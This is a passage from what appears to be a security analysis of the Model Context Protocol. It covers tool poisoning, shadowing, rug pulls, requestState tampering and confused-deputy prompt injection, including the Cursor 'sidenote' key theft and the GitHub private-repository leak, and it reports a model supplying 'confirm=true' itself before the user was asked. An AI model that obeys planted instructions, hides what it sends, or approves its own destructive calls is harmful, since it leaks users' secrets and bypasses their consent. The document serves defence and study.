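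3. The developer recognises the server's name, opens the link and approves access to the developer's own code-hosting account.
4. The server assumes that the attacker gave the approval and stores the resulting token under the attacker's account. The attacker can now use the developer's code-hosting account through the server.

The rules about displaying addresses do not help here, because the developer's client was not involved. The specification requires the server to check that the person who opens the link is the person it made the link for. One method is to send users first to a page on the server's own domain. That page compares the account logged in to the browser with the account that made the request, and forwards the user to the code-hosting service only if they match.

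### Roots

Roots show a server which directories or files the host treats as relevant. Each root is a file address with an optional name. The list of roots gives the server information, including the names of folders on the user's machine, but does not change which files the server can open.

The specification did not always make clear that roots are only guidance. The revision of 18 June 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) states that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate". The July 2026 text calls them "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and adds that the protocol does not enforce them. The Ruby development kit's page on *Roots* still uses the older description.

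The newer wording fits how local servers run. The Model Context Protocol instructions for connecting a local file server warn that it has the permissions of the user's account. The operating system checks those permissions, not the list of roots, so the list restricts only servers that compare each path with it before opening a file. A malicious formatter can ignore the list or never ask for it. Enforcing the list requires something outside the server that blocks access to other files, such as a container that holds only the project folder.

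Even with an honest server, roots can loosen a limit that the user has set. The MCP project's reference file server accepts a list of allowed directories either from the user, in the start-up command, or from the client, as roots. According to the server's documentation, reproduced in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, any roots the client supplies "completely replace" the directories in the command. The documentation recommends using roots because they allow changes without a restart.

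Suppose the developer uses this server under one of the handshake revisions:

1. The developer starts the file server with one allowed directory, the project folder.
2. The host connects and declares support for roots, so the server asks for the list.
3. The host sends the folder currently open in the editor. The developer had been looking for a stray file and opened the whole home directory.
4. The server discards the project folder from its list and puts the home directory in its place.

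The assistant can now read and edit everything in the home directory, including any credentials stored there. No one attacked the developer, and the server's path check works as intended. The start-up command still names only the project folder, so a developer who inspected it would believe the old limit applied, although the server offers a tool that lists the directories currently allowed. That list can grow during a session, because the client can announce a change at any time and the server then requests the list again.

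The client and server negotiated wider access than the user had granted. A safer server would accept only roots that fall inside the start-up directories. Another file server, written in Rust, avoids this problem by ignoring the client's roots unless the user enables them, according to Glama's *CLI Command Options*.

### Multi Round-Trip Requests

The July 2026 revision kept all three features but changed how servers make these requests. Take an example with elicitation. The developer asks the assistant to delete three duplicate issues, and the issue-tracker server wants confirmation:

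1. The client sends `tools/call` with the three issue numbers and declares that it supports elicitation forms.
2. The server returns a result marked `input_required`. A field called `inputRequests` contains the form, which asks "Delete 3 issues?", under a label such as `confirm`. A second field, `requestState`, records where the server stopped. This ends the first request.
3. The host shows the form and the developer accepts.
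4. The client sends the same call again with a new message number. It adds the developer's answer under `confirm` in a field called `inputResponses`, and returns `requestState` unchanged.
5. The server checks the answer and the state, deletes the issues and returns a result marked `complete`.

Under the older revisions, the server kept the first request open while it waited for the developer's answer. Operators who ran many copies of a server had to route the answer to the waiting copy or have the copies share their records. Now any copy that has the necessary keys and data can handle step 4.

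Servers may now send requests to a client only while handling a request from it, which earlier revisions recommended but did not require. Every prompt therefore traces back to something the user or the user's agent started, according to the release-candidate announcement from the Model Context Protocol project. A malicious server can still send a request whenever the model calls one of its tools.

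The ban on requests for undeclared features applies to the server, so the client's code determines whether it answers one anyway. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, part of the Ruby kit's documentation, describes a client that answers automatically if the programmer has registered a handler (code for that type of request) and raises an error otherwise. The documentation tells programmers to declare the features that match their handlers because servers send only what the client declared, but a dishonest server might not follow that rule. A host that wants to prevent the formatter from using sampling should therefore omit both the declaration and the sampling handler from the formatter's client.

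Automatic handlers are a problem for servers too, because a server that receives `accept` cannot be sure that a person agreed. The Ruby documentation, for example, includes a handler that accepts a form and fills in a fixed name without asking anyone.

A server may also reply `input_required` repeatedly, and the protocol sets no maximum. The Ruby, Python and TypeScript SDKs stop after ten rounds by default. This prevents an endless loop but only weakly limits spending, because a single reply can contain several sampling requests.

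### How one user's state reaches another

The client carries `requestState` between the two calls, so a hostile client can change it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a server that stores its progress as readable text (step 1, three files, delete). If the client returns step 2 with a different file, the server continues from there as though the user had already confirmed, and deletes a file it never asked the user about.

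Encoding the text does not protect it. The Model Context Protocol project's release-candidate announcement illustrated the feature with a `requestState` in Base64, a common encoding that anyone can reverse. It decodes to an unprotected step number and list of files. The specification's own example, which has a placeholder for an encrypted and authenticated value, is the better one for server authors to copy.

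The same weakness can give one user access to another's data. Suppose the issue-tracker server has a tool that exports a project after the user confirms, and the server writes the user's name, the project and the step reached into `requestState` as plain text. An attacker with an account there starts exporting their own project and receives the state. They replace their name and project with the developer's and send the state back. If the server takes the user's identity from the state rather than from the access token sent with the request, it exports the developer's private project to the attacker.

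An integrity check stops this attack because the attacker cannot compute a matching code for the edited state without the server's secret key. Other ways of misusing a state each need their own check.

| What the attacker sends | What the server has to check |
|---|---|
| Their own state, edited to name the developer | The code computed with the secret key |
| An exact copy of the developer's state, taken from a log | Whether the user named in the state matches the user in the verified access token |
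| A state issued before the project's owner withdrew their access | An expiry time inside the state, and current permissions |
| A state from one confirmed export, attached to a request for another | A record inside the state of the original tool and its arguments |
| A valid state, sent twice | A list, kept by the server, of the states it has already used |

The Model Context Protocol requires servers that need a state to work only once to enforce this separately, because checking the user, the expiry time and the original request does not guarantee it. Körbächer adds that sensitive contents need encryption, because an integrity check does not hide them. He also warns against rebuilding program objects from a state before checking it, because a crafted state could then make the server run the attacker's code.

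State can also cross between users after the call has finished. The July 2026 revision has no sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls gives it a name, or handle. For example, if the export takes a few minutes, the server returns the handle `export-1042`, and the model later passes it to a download tool. An attacker who receives `export-1043` for their own export can guess `export-1042` and request it. If the server checks only that the export exists, the attacker can download the developer's project using a valid access token, without tampering with anything.

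Long random handles would prevent guessing, but they can still leak. The old session identifier travelled in a message header, whereas the model has to read a handle to pass it on. The release-candidate announcement presents this visibility as an advantage because the model can combine handles from different tools. But the handle is then in the model's context, so an instruction planted by another server could get the model to send it elsewhere.

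A better protection is to store each export under both the handle and the user's identity, taken from the verified access token, so that a stolen handle is useless to anyone else. The Model Context Protocol security guidance forbids servers to treat a handle as proof of identity. It also recommends generating handles randomly, storing them by user and making them expire.

### Why the maintainers deprecated sampling and roots

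The maintainers deprecated sampling and roots in the July 2026 revision, mainly because few programs used them. Van Gent (2026) argues in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that little-used features still burden everyone who implements the protocol. Few clients supported sampling, though it had been available since the first revision. A correct implementation of it needs human approval, a way to select models and support for tool loops. Roots had the further problem that servers were free to ignore them.

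Security was a secondary argument. Van Gent considers sampling more dangerous than roots because it can be used for prompt injection and data theft. Roots reveal the layout of the user's files, which could help a server look for files outside the directories it was meant to use.

He concludes that deprecation introduces no new security concerns. However, the suggested replacements have drawbacks. A server that used sampling should now contact a model provider directly. The formatter would therefore need its own credential and network access, which it did not need before. It would send the developer's text to a provider that its author chose, and the host could no longer review the prompt. In return, the formatter would stop using the developer's quota and could no longer ask the host for other servers' context. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the host ever reviewed sampling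 requests properly.

In place of roots, servers should receive directories through their configuration, resource addresses or the arguments of each tool call. Arguments are less safe than configuration. The user or operator sets the configuration, but the model writes the arguments, and text planted in an issue can influence which path it chooses. A path in an argument only specifies where the server should work for that call, so the server still needs a fixed limit set elsewhere.

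According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), both features can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. The revision planned for 30 March 2027 will therefore still contain them, and the maintainers may keep them longer. Until they are removed, they work as before. Programs that use them should log a warning, but that warning reaches programmers, not the person whose quota a server is using. The options for requesting other servers' context will be removed no later than sampling itself.

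Removing the features from the specification will not remove them from existing software either. Van Gent notes that programs that agree on an older revision can still use them, so a malicious server that poses as an old one could still reach sampling in a client that supports both old and new revisions. Hosts that do not need sampling can remove the code that answers sampling requests before 2027, under every revision they support. Elicitation is not deprecated, so hosts will have to keep handling misleading forms and links.

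## Approving tools by their descriptions

Some hosts ask the user to approve a tool before the model can call it. When the developer connects the text formatter, for instance, the host might display the name `format_text`, the description "Tidies a passage of text" and an "Allow" button. The developer's click could mean several things, none of which fully limits what the formatter can do.

| What the developer may have approved | How the formatter can still do something else |
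|---|---|
| The name `format_text` | Its author can attach the name to any function, and another server can use the same name. |
| The description on the screen | The host may shorten it and leave out an instruction that the model will read. |
| The full definition that the model reads | The definition can describe the tidying accurately and omit that the program also copies credentials. |
| The code behind the tool | The developer has probably not read it, and the next update replaces it. |
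| One call with the arguments shown | The developer can check what the formatter receives, but not what it does afterwards. |

Approving each call gives the developer the most control, but only if the host asks for approval. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced tool calls through the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and kits for building agents. By default, 32 of them let an ordinary call through without asking, including 16 of the 25 finished applications.

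Servers rarely make up for this. From a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Some of the other destructive tools only require an argument such as `confirm=true`, which the model can supply itself. In one set of tests, a model did so on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before anyone had asked the user.

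### Tool poisoning

A tool's description is supposed to influence the model. Schlapbach (2026) explains in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* that the description conveys what a tool's inputs are and when and why to use them. Tool poisoning exploits this by placing a prompt injection in the tool's name, description or schema. The model reads that text along with the user's request, even if it never calls the tool.

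The security company Invariant Labs gave the first public demonstrations on 1 April 2025. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an attack on the code editor Cursor:

1. A malicious server offered a tool that added two numbers. The tool also had an unexplained text argument, `sidenote`.
2. Its description included an instruction to read a configuration file and a private login key, put their contents in `sidenote`, and not mention this to the user.
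3. The user asked for a sum. Cursor's model read both files and prepared a call that contained them.
4. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments, so the key stayed out of sight.

Cursor's model, not the server, read both files using the editor's access and passed them on, so the same attack would work for a remote server with no access to the user's disk. The user approved the call without seeing what it would send, which shows how approval of a single call can fail.

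In a second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a legitimate email server and a malicious server. The malicious server had an addition tool whose description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. The model then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing, and it doesn't require the malicious tool to run.

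The formatter could do the same to the issue tracker. Its description might claim that comments will fail unless they include the text of the latest private issue. The developer would then see only calls to the issue tracker, which they trust. Blocking calls to `format_text` would not help, because its description would still be in the model's context. The host would have to keep the tool's whole definition out of that context.

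### Approvals tied to names

A malicious server can also reuse the name of another server's tool. Suppose the issue tracker offers `read_issue` and the formatter adds a tool with the same name. A host that identifies tools by name alone may send a call meant for the issue tracker to the formatter, which receives the arguments and can return an invented issue. If the developer has told the host to always allow `read_issue`, that permission may cover both tools.

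Gaire and colleagues describe attackers who register servers or tools that mimic trusted ones, or who exploit weak naming rules to redirect calls. They also call this shadowing, although it works differently from Invariant Labs' email attack. A host can prevent name collisions by labeling each connection, adding that label to the names of the connection's tools, and storing permissions under the combined names. The host has to choose the label, because servers choose the names they report.

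A flaw in Cursor showed what can happen when an approval depends on a name. Projects in Cursor can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, giving each a name, a command that starts it and the command's arguments. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and then remembered only its name. An attacker who could edit a shared project could therefore proceed as follows:

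1. Add an entry with a harmless command.
2. Wait for a colleague to open the project and approve the entry.
3. Replace the command with a malicious one and leave the name unchanged.
4. Have the new command run on the colleague's machine, without a prompt, every time they open the project.

The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 on the standard ten-point scale. Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on 29 July. When they tested that version, any edit to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new prompt.

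The approval now depends on the text of the entry, which is much safer, but the same entry may not always run the same program. If its command fetches the latest version of a package, the package's author can change the program without changing the entry.

### Definitions that change after approval

Tool definitions can change in the same way. A malicious server can present a harmless description and replace it once the user has approved the tool, an attack known as a rug pull. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* describes a server that did this to take a user's message history through a separate WhatsApp server. Some clients showed the first description but did not tell the user when it changed.

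Honest developers also change their tools' definitions. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that can run commands on the user's machine. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a programmer would consider the update compatible. But the same command text can do different things in different shells, so a rule about which commands to allow may no longer have its intended effect.

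Ameur and colleagues tested how software handles such changes by building a server that altered its file-reading tool during a session. The new version dropped a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an argument for a web address, but kept the same name and description. They ran four products against this server and examined four others through source code or documentation. None of the eight asked for new approval or documented that it would, though the documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor was inconclusive. VS Code, for example, keeps a tool's approval as long as the tool's name is unchanged.

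The protocol does not require a new approval either. Under the handshake revisions, a server could notify the client that its tool list had changed. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that this notification exists to refresh the client's stored list, not to renew the user's consent. A server could also change a definition without sending the notification and wait for the client to fetch the list again.

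In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, clients receive these notifications only if they subscribe to them. Each tool list also carries a `ttlMs` value, which suggests how many milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh. Suppose the formatter runs remotely and sets this to one hour:

1. At 09:00 the client fetches the list and the developer approves `format_text`.
2. At 09:10 the author changes both the definition and the program behind it.
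3. Unless a notification arrives, the client can keep using the old definition until 10:00. Its calls already reach the new program.
4. At 10:00 the client fetches the new definition and gives it to the model. The approval from 09:00 still applies unless the host compares the two versions.

A longer lifetime therefore keeps the approved text in use for longer, but doesn't prevent the program from changing. It can also delay a repair, because an honest author who withdraws a poisoned description has to wait for clients to fetch the list again. The server sets the lifetime, so a malicious server can set whatever value suits its attack.

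### Read-only labels

Servers can attach annotations to a tool, such as `readOnlyHint` for a tool that changes nothing and `destructiveHint` for one that may do lasting damage. The server sets these labels itself, so the formatter can mark `format_text` as read-only and still write to any file the developer has permission to change. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

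The risk depends on how the host uses the label. A false label removes a safeguard if the host skips a question because a tool is labelled read-only, but only wastes a few seconds of the user's time if the host asks an extra question because a tool is labelled destructive. According to Yao and colleagues, VS Code normally asks before tool calls, except for tools marked read-only. OpenAI's Codex CLI also skips the question for some combinations of labels that indicate a safe tool. In 39 of the 41 hosts and kits, labelling a tool destructive made no difference to whether the host asked.

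### Tests of clients and models

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven clients with four poisoned tools in November 2025. The tools were meant to make the client read sensitive files, log the user's activity, display a link that hid its real destination, and download and run a script. The paper rated a client "safe" if it prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if the attack succeeded undetected.

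| Client | Read files | Log activity | Disguise a link | Run a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

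These ratings reflect more than the clients' own defences. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue stopped the file-reading attack because their model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to carry it out. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from the disguised link because they run in a text terminal, which could not produce one. Cursor and Cline ran the script only when explicitly instructed to, so that test does not show that a poisoned description alone would have been enough. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly.

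Huang and colleagues' test cannot establish their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Cursor, by far the worst performer, ran on several models under its default setting, while most of the other clients used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Desktop and Claude Code used the same model and received different ratings, so the client probably has some effect, but the study doesn't show how much.

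MCPTox, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues summarise, compares how 20 agents respond to 1,312 malicious test cases written for 45 live servers with 353 tools. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks can also fail without a refusal, because a model may ignore a planted instruction or fail to carry it out.

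Both of those models are at least a year and a half old, so the rates are weak evidence about the models that hosts run in late 2026. Models still differ, though. When Yao and colleagues planted instructions in the data a tool returned, rather than in its description, the attack worked in 153 of 240 runs with Qwen3.7-Flash and in none with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Showing and pinning definitions

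Invariant Labs recommended that clients show users the full description and mark the parts that only the model would normally see. In April 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, also called for clients to show descriptions and alert users to any changes. Either measure would have given Cursor's users a chance to notice the instruction about `sidenote`. The host also has to reveal or remove unusual characters, because some are invisible on most screens but a model can still read them.

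A host can detect later changes to a tool's definition by pinning the approved version. It computes a hash, a short value derived from the approved text, and compares it with the hash of each new version. A toy hash, for example, could number the letters from 1 for "a" to 26 for "z" and count a space as 0. The total starts at 0, and for each character the hash function multiplies the total by 3, adds the character's number and keeps the last two digits. For "tidy text", the totals are 20, 69, 11, 58, 74, 42, 31, 17 and 71, so the hash is 71.

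Suppose the formatter's whole description is "tidy text" and its only argument is `text`. The host could hash the description alone, or it could hash the description followed by the arguments. In the second case, it hashes "tidy text text" and gets 30.

| Change after approval | Hash of the description | Hash of description and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 30 |
| The description becomes "tidy texts" | 32 | 53 |
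| The tool gains an argument called `path` | 71 | 99 |
| The server starts keeping a copy of every passage | 71 | 30 |

A scanner that hashes only a tool's description will miss a new argument in the tool's schema. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner with pinning as one of its features, ten days after the first demonstrations. Ameur and colleagues found that version 0.4.2 hashed only the description, so it gave no warning when their test server widened the schema. The scanner dropped this kind of pinning in version 0.4.6.

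A real host also needs a much stronger hash. The toy version has only 100 possible values, so an attacker could reword a malicious description until its hash was 71. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Even a perfect hash of the full definition can't detect the change in the table's last row. If the formatter runs on its author's own machine, the author can add the code that keeps copies at any time without changing the name, description or schema that the host checks. The user can also pin a local server's package by fixing its version and checking a hash of its files, but this is impossible with a remote server because the client never receives the code. Ameur and colleagues tested several approval rules in staged attacks, and none of them caught a change of behaviour behind an unchanged schema.

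### Signatures and renewed consent

A hash shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. ETDI, a 2025 proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, adds a publisher's signature and a version number to each definition. According to Ameur and colleagues, users must also approve each new version. If an intruder altered the formatter's description without the publisher's key, the signature check would fail. But an attacker who is the publisher can sign the poisoned description. As with signed feature certificates, the signature identifies the author but does not describe the program's behaviour. A dishonest publisher could also change the remote program without issuing a new version.

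When asked to renew consent, the user then has to catch any harmful change that carries a valid signature. Asking after every change is the simplest rule, but Ameur and colleagues show how many requests it produces. They examined 604 releases of 39 public servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and counted how often each of four rules would have required renewed consent for an existing tool.

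| When the host asks again | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| When the new schema allows something the old one did not | 645 |
| When some old calls may no longer work | 617 |

The last rule prompts users about the wrong changes. It would not have prompted them about Desktop Commander's new shell argument, because old calls still worked, but it would prompt them about an update that only restricted a tool. Of 580 compatible changes, 412 widened what the schema allowed in some way. At least 76 added or widened an argument that affected what the tool acted on, where it sent data or how it ran. A few servers accounted for most of these.

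Ameur and colleagues propose the third rule in the table. Their program, SchemaCaps, compares the sets of inputs that the old and new schemas accept. It keeps the approval if the new schema accepts nothing extra. If the new schema accepts more, or the program cannot determine whether it does, it requests approval again. This catches the shell argument with about half as many requests as asking after every schema change.

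However, SchemaCaps ignores changes to descriptions by design, so a rug pull that only adds a poisoned description would not trigger a question. A host could also pin the description, but 807 of the 2,004 changes affected only a description or title, so the combination would trigger at least about 1,450 questions and lose much of the reduction in questions.

### Approval fatigue

People who face many prompts may start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. A host that asked for approval after every change to a tool's definition would have shown an average of 51 prompts per server over the 21 months that Ameur and colleagues studied, not counting prompts for new tools. One server added two file-path arguments to 37 of its tools, so a host that asked about each tool separately would show at least 37 prompts for what is essentially one change.

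Applications can also ask users for approval before individual calls. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in their study and found that 60.7% of the pairs would run the tool without an enforced approval. They calculated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as safe. The remaining pairs involved destructive tools whose servers had labelled them read-only or non-destructive. But users would also face many more needless prompts. For tools that an automatic filter had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

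These figures measure how many approval questions hosts would ask, but they do not cover how carefully people would answer. Yao and colleagues state that they did not examine whether users read the prompts, and Ameur and colleagues leave a study with real users to future work. Huang and colleagues assume in their threat model that users tend to approve calls without careful inspection, but they did not measure this. Approval fatigue is therefore reasonable to expect, but none of these studies shows how many prompts cause it or how often it lets an attack through.

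Some careless approvals may happen simply because the dialog hides part of what the user is approving. Cursor's dialog hid the stolen key in April 2025, and Huang and colleagues report that Claude Desktop and Cline made users scroll sideways to see the full arguments. Even an attentive user can miss an attack in such a dialog. Hosts could make approval requests easier to judge by grouping identical changes and showing only what is new. After an update to the formatter, for example, the developer could see "`format_text` can now be given a file path" instead of the whole definition.

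## Honest servers misdirected by text in their data

A stranger can misuse the developer's three servers by filing an issue, even if all three are honest and the host shows each tool's full definition, detects every change and ties each approval to the right server. This is possible because the model reads the issue and can call any tool the developer has approved.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

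Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own installation, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the set of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities in the security sense, because a user without access to the billing file would have had no reference to it that they could pass to the compiler.

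A host that runs a language model has the same weakness on a larger scale. It can use the developer's authority over every connected server, and the model chooses which calls to make based on a context that mixes the developer's request with text written by strangers. A `tools/call` message has no field to record whose instructions led to the call.

### Three permitted calls

The developer's project is open source, so anyone can file an issue. The project folder holds `deploy.env`, an unpublished settings file that contains a database password. A stranger files issue 214, a plausible bug report that ends by asking for the deployment settings to be posted in a comment so that others can reproduce the fault. The developer asks the assistant to summarise the issue, and the model also follows the stranger's request.

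| Call | Authority it uses | Why the host permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read issue 214 | The developer's tracker token | The developer asked for a summary |
| Read `deploy.env` | The developer's account on the machine | The file is in the project folder |
| Comment on issue 214 | The developer's tracker token | The developer has allowed the commenting tool |

The password is now public, although both servers did exactly what they were built to do.

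The developer would want a rule that text from private files must not reach public comments. A per-tool permission cannot express this rule, because it applies to one call at a time and the rule depends on what the model read earlier. If the developer had asked the assistant to post sample settings from the public manual, the call would have used the same tool and destination. Only the origin of the text would differ, and the call does not record that. The host could search comments for passwords, but a model can also leak a secret in translated or reworded form. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that allows or denies access to each resource. Information-flow control, by contrast, tags data with its origin and tracks it across the system.

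### Counting the flows

With *n* servers, data can flow from each one to *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) directed flows. Five servers have 20 flows. Three servers have six, and the developer has a legitimate use for all six.

| From | To | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| File server | Issue tracker | Post an error log |
| File server | Formatter | Tidy the project's manual |
| Issue tracker | File server | Save a reporter's sample data as a test |
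| Issue tracker | Formatter | Tidy a long bug report |
| Formatter | File server | Save the tidied manual |
| Formatter | Issue tracker | Post a tidied comment |

The count leaves out flows that start and end at the same server, such as from a private project to a public one. Including them gives 9 flows for three servers and 25 for five. The attack through issue 214 also depended on where the instruction came from. If any server can supply the instruction, supply the data or send the data out, there are 27 combinations for three servers and 125 for five, too many for a user to approve one by one.

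Under Willison's simpler "lethal trifecta" test, data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. In a post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) concludes that risk depends on the whole set of tools used together in a session, not on any single server. The post cites a demonstration in which the text of a malicious calendar event reached a code-execution tool through an honest calendar server.

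### The GitHub demonstration

The best-known case involved only one server, the official one for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* described the attack on 26 May 2025. The researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones, then filed an issue on the public repository containing instructions for an AI model. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The model read the private repositories and put the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read them.

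Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the model could reach the private repositories because the server worked with the user's own account. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". Invariant Labs found no bug in the server's code and argued that GitHub could not solve the problem with server-side patches alone.

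GitHub nevertheless made several changes to the server. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the remote server would scan tool-call inputs in public repositories and block exposed secrets such as credentials, unless the user chose to proceed. The scan might catch the password in `deploy.env`, but it would probably miss a salary or a travel plan, which does not look like a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter, on by default, that removes invisible characters and hidden markup from issues and pull requests but leaves malicious instructions in visible text.

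The December release also introduced lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In public repositories, it shows the model only content from people who can push changes to the code. This would have stopped the demonstration, since the attacker could not push changes, but it would also stop the developer from summarising a stranger's bug report. GitHub therefore says users can turn lockdown off for jobs such as sorting issues and detecting spam, provided they have other safeguards.

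Lockdown mode later proved to have a flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026), an entry from June, lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected and rates the severity at 6.0 out of 10. When several people used one server over HTTP, the server checked who could push to a repository with the first user's token, regardless of who was asking. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that users who can see different repositories could therefore get wrong answers, and a stranger's text could reach the model. If the first user's token expired, the check failed for everyone until a restart. The Positive Technologies entry describes an error in the safeguard, not a known theft, but the server was still a confused deputy because it used one person's authority to answer another person's request.

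### Separate sessions and questions at the crossing

The simplest defence removes one part of the trifecta. The developer could read strangers' issues in one conversation, with no access to private files and no commenting tool, and do private work in another that never loads public issues. GitHub's server partly supports this by letting users enable individual tools. Each conversation needs a fresh context, and the developer should not paste a summary from the first into the second, since a stranger's instruction may be copied with it. Fixing a bug that a stranger reported is harder to split up, because the assistant has to read the report, change the code and reply.

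Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own guardrail software can enforce. The software compares the repository and owner in each call with those in earlier calls and blocks any mismatch. In the demonstration, the rule would have stopped the model from opening a private repository after reading the public issue. It would not protect `deploy.env`, because calls to the file server don't include a repository name. It would also block a harmless comparison of two public projects.

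A host can also ask the user before data crosses from one server to another. In Maloyan and Namiot's isolation test, asking cut attack success by about half. Forbidding the flow cut it far more but blocked more legitimate work. The host has to do the asking. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) describe the host as the last programmable control point before a tool runs, with a view of both the tools and the state of the task. They found that existing defences concentrate on individual tools and leave gaps in how the host coordinates them.

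A useful question would include information missing from the call itself, such as "Post text from `deploy.env` where anyone can read it? The assistant has just read an issue by a stranger." To ask this question, and only when it applies, the host has to track where the text came from.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control supplies that knowledge by labelling data. *SPA* (2026) traces its two halves to older security models. Bell and LaPadula's model keeps sensitive data from unauthorised readers, and Biba's keeps untrustworthy data from influencing important actions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version for MCP in which each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a set of permitted readers. A result that draws on several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people permitted to read all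 of them may read it.

The host keeps one label for the model's whole context and updates it after each step. Suppose it treats the developer's request as trusted and not secret:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's request | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone |
| Issue 214 | Untrusted, anyone | Untrusted, anyone |
| `deploy.env` | Trusted, developer only | Untrusted, developer only |

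The next call would publish a comment. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines two policies the host could apply. "Trusted action" permits a call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. "Permitted flow" permits sending data only if every recipient may already read it. The comment violates both policies. If the model had read only the issue, the comment would have satisfied the second, so the assistant could still reply to strangers about public matters.

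Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages allows a message that passes either test. Otherwise it names the people who would gain access and lets the user decide. The developer can therefore publish private text on purpose. The model can also publish it by mistake, as long as nothing untrusted has entered the context.

MCP messages have a general metadata field, `_meta`, that can carry these labels without breaking software that ignores them. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the GitHub server's results and experimental checks to Copilot CLI, a command-line assistant. Users have to enable both. The checks cover only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other servers.

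### Who assigns the labels

A label's reliability depends on the judgement used to assign it. GitHub's scheme, documented on pkg.go.dev, treats files from public repositories as untrusted because outsiders can contribute to them, and files from private repositories as trusted. A search that returns both public and private issues gets a single private label, since the model can mix the items once they are in the same context. The documentation treats issue text as untrusted even in private repositories, whereas Microsoft's account describes private issues as trusted. The stricter choice seems right because a private issue may quote a customer's email.

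Honest servers can label their own output, but the host can't rely on labels from the formatter, whose author could mark anything "trusted". The host should instead assume that the formatter's output may contain anything from its input, so it should keep the input's confidentiality label and mark the output untrusted. Many servers will supply no labels. *APPA* (2026) labels their results "unknown", and a check that needs the missing label fails if no rule resolves it. In March 2026, the MCP project was still discussing standard annotations for trust and sensitivity, and the main proposal was in draft.

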